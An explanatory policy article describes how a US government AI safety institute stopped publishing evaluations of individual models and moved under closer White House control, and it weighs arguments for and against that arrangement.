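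The halt is hard to date. The institute published its last major public evaluation, of Kimi K3, on 23 July, and in August members of Congress were already asking why reports about the safety of certain systems had stopped. The evidence for a deliberate stop is the AP's reporting and those questions from Congress, because the gap by itself would prove little. The five evaluations published after the institute was renamed came out about ten weeks apart on average, with one interval of 20 weeks, and about 15 weeks had passed since the last one when the AP's story appeared in early November.

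The Wilson Center's audit, dated the same August, counted reports already published, so it would not have detected a stop that began that month. The institute's joint guidance on AI agents and Scale AI's chemistry benchmark still came out in October, but outsiders no longer got new information about particular models.

The institute was never very independent. It has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president appoints, and Biden told it to report its findings to him every year. Under Trump, White House officials came closer to running it. Around April 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute jointly with the Commerce Department. That was around the time Burns lost his job, and several months before Congress began asking about the missing reports.

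The institute's third name followed from Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows how quickly staff obeyed, as the agency last edited it on the afternoon of 30 September.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

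Eight days later Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the move had been scaled back or was still under way.

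Supporters of the arrangement think it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The June order strengthens this argument. If the institute finds that a model can break into power stations, the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security have to act. A commerce secretary cannot give orders to any of them, but someone in the White House can at least call them to the same meeting.

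Opponents fear that officials will change or hold back findings to please the president or the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy for the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thought the choice of Clayton and a Pentagon official for the new force showed that the government was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, and giving less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

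The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of finding. Closer control would probably help with a secret result about a dangerous model, because the right agencies need to act on it quickly. It would do harm when a hospital or bank is deciding which model to buy, because the buyer cannot check the work and needs to trust that nobody edited it. The institute cannot compel anyone, so much of its influence outside the government depends on that trust. As long as it publishes nothing about individual models, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is altering its findings.

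The arrangement could also make the institute less durable. White House staff change with the president far more completely than NIST's staff. In January 2025 Trump's officials found the institute inside a measurement agency, with contracts, employees and work in progress, and had to decide what to do with it. If its senior people work for the president's advisers when his term ends in January 2029, their posts could disappear, and the next administration would inherit whatever staff and agreements remained at NIST.
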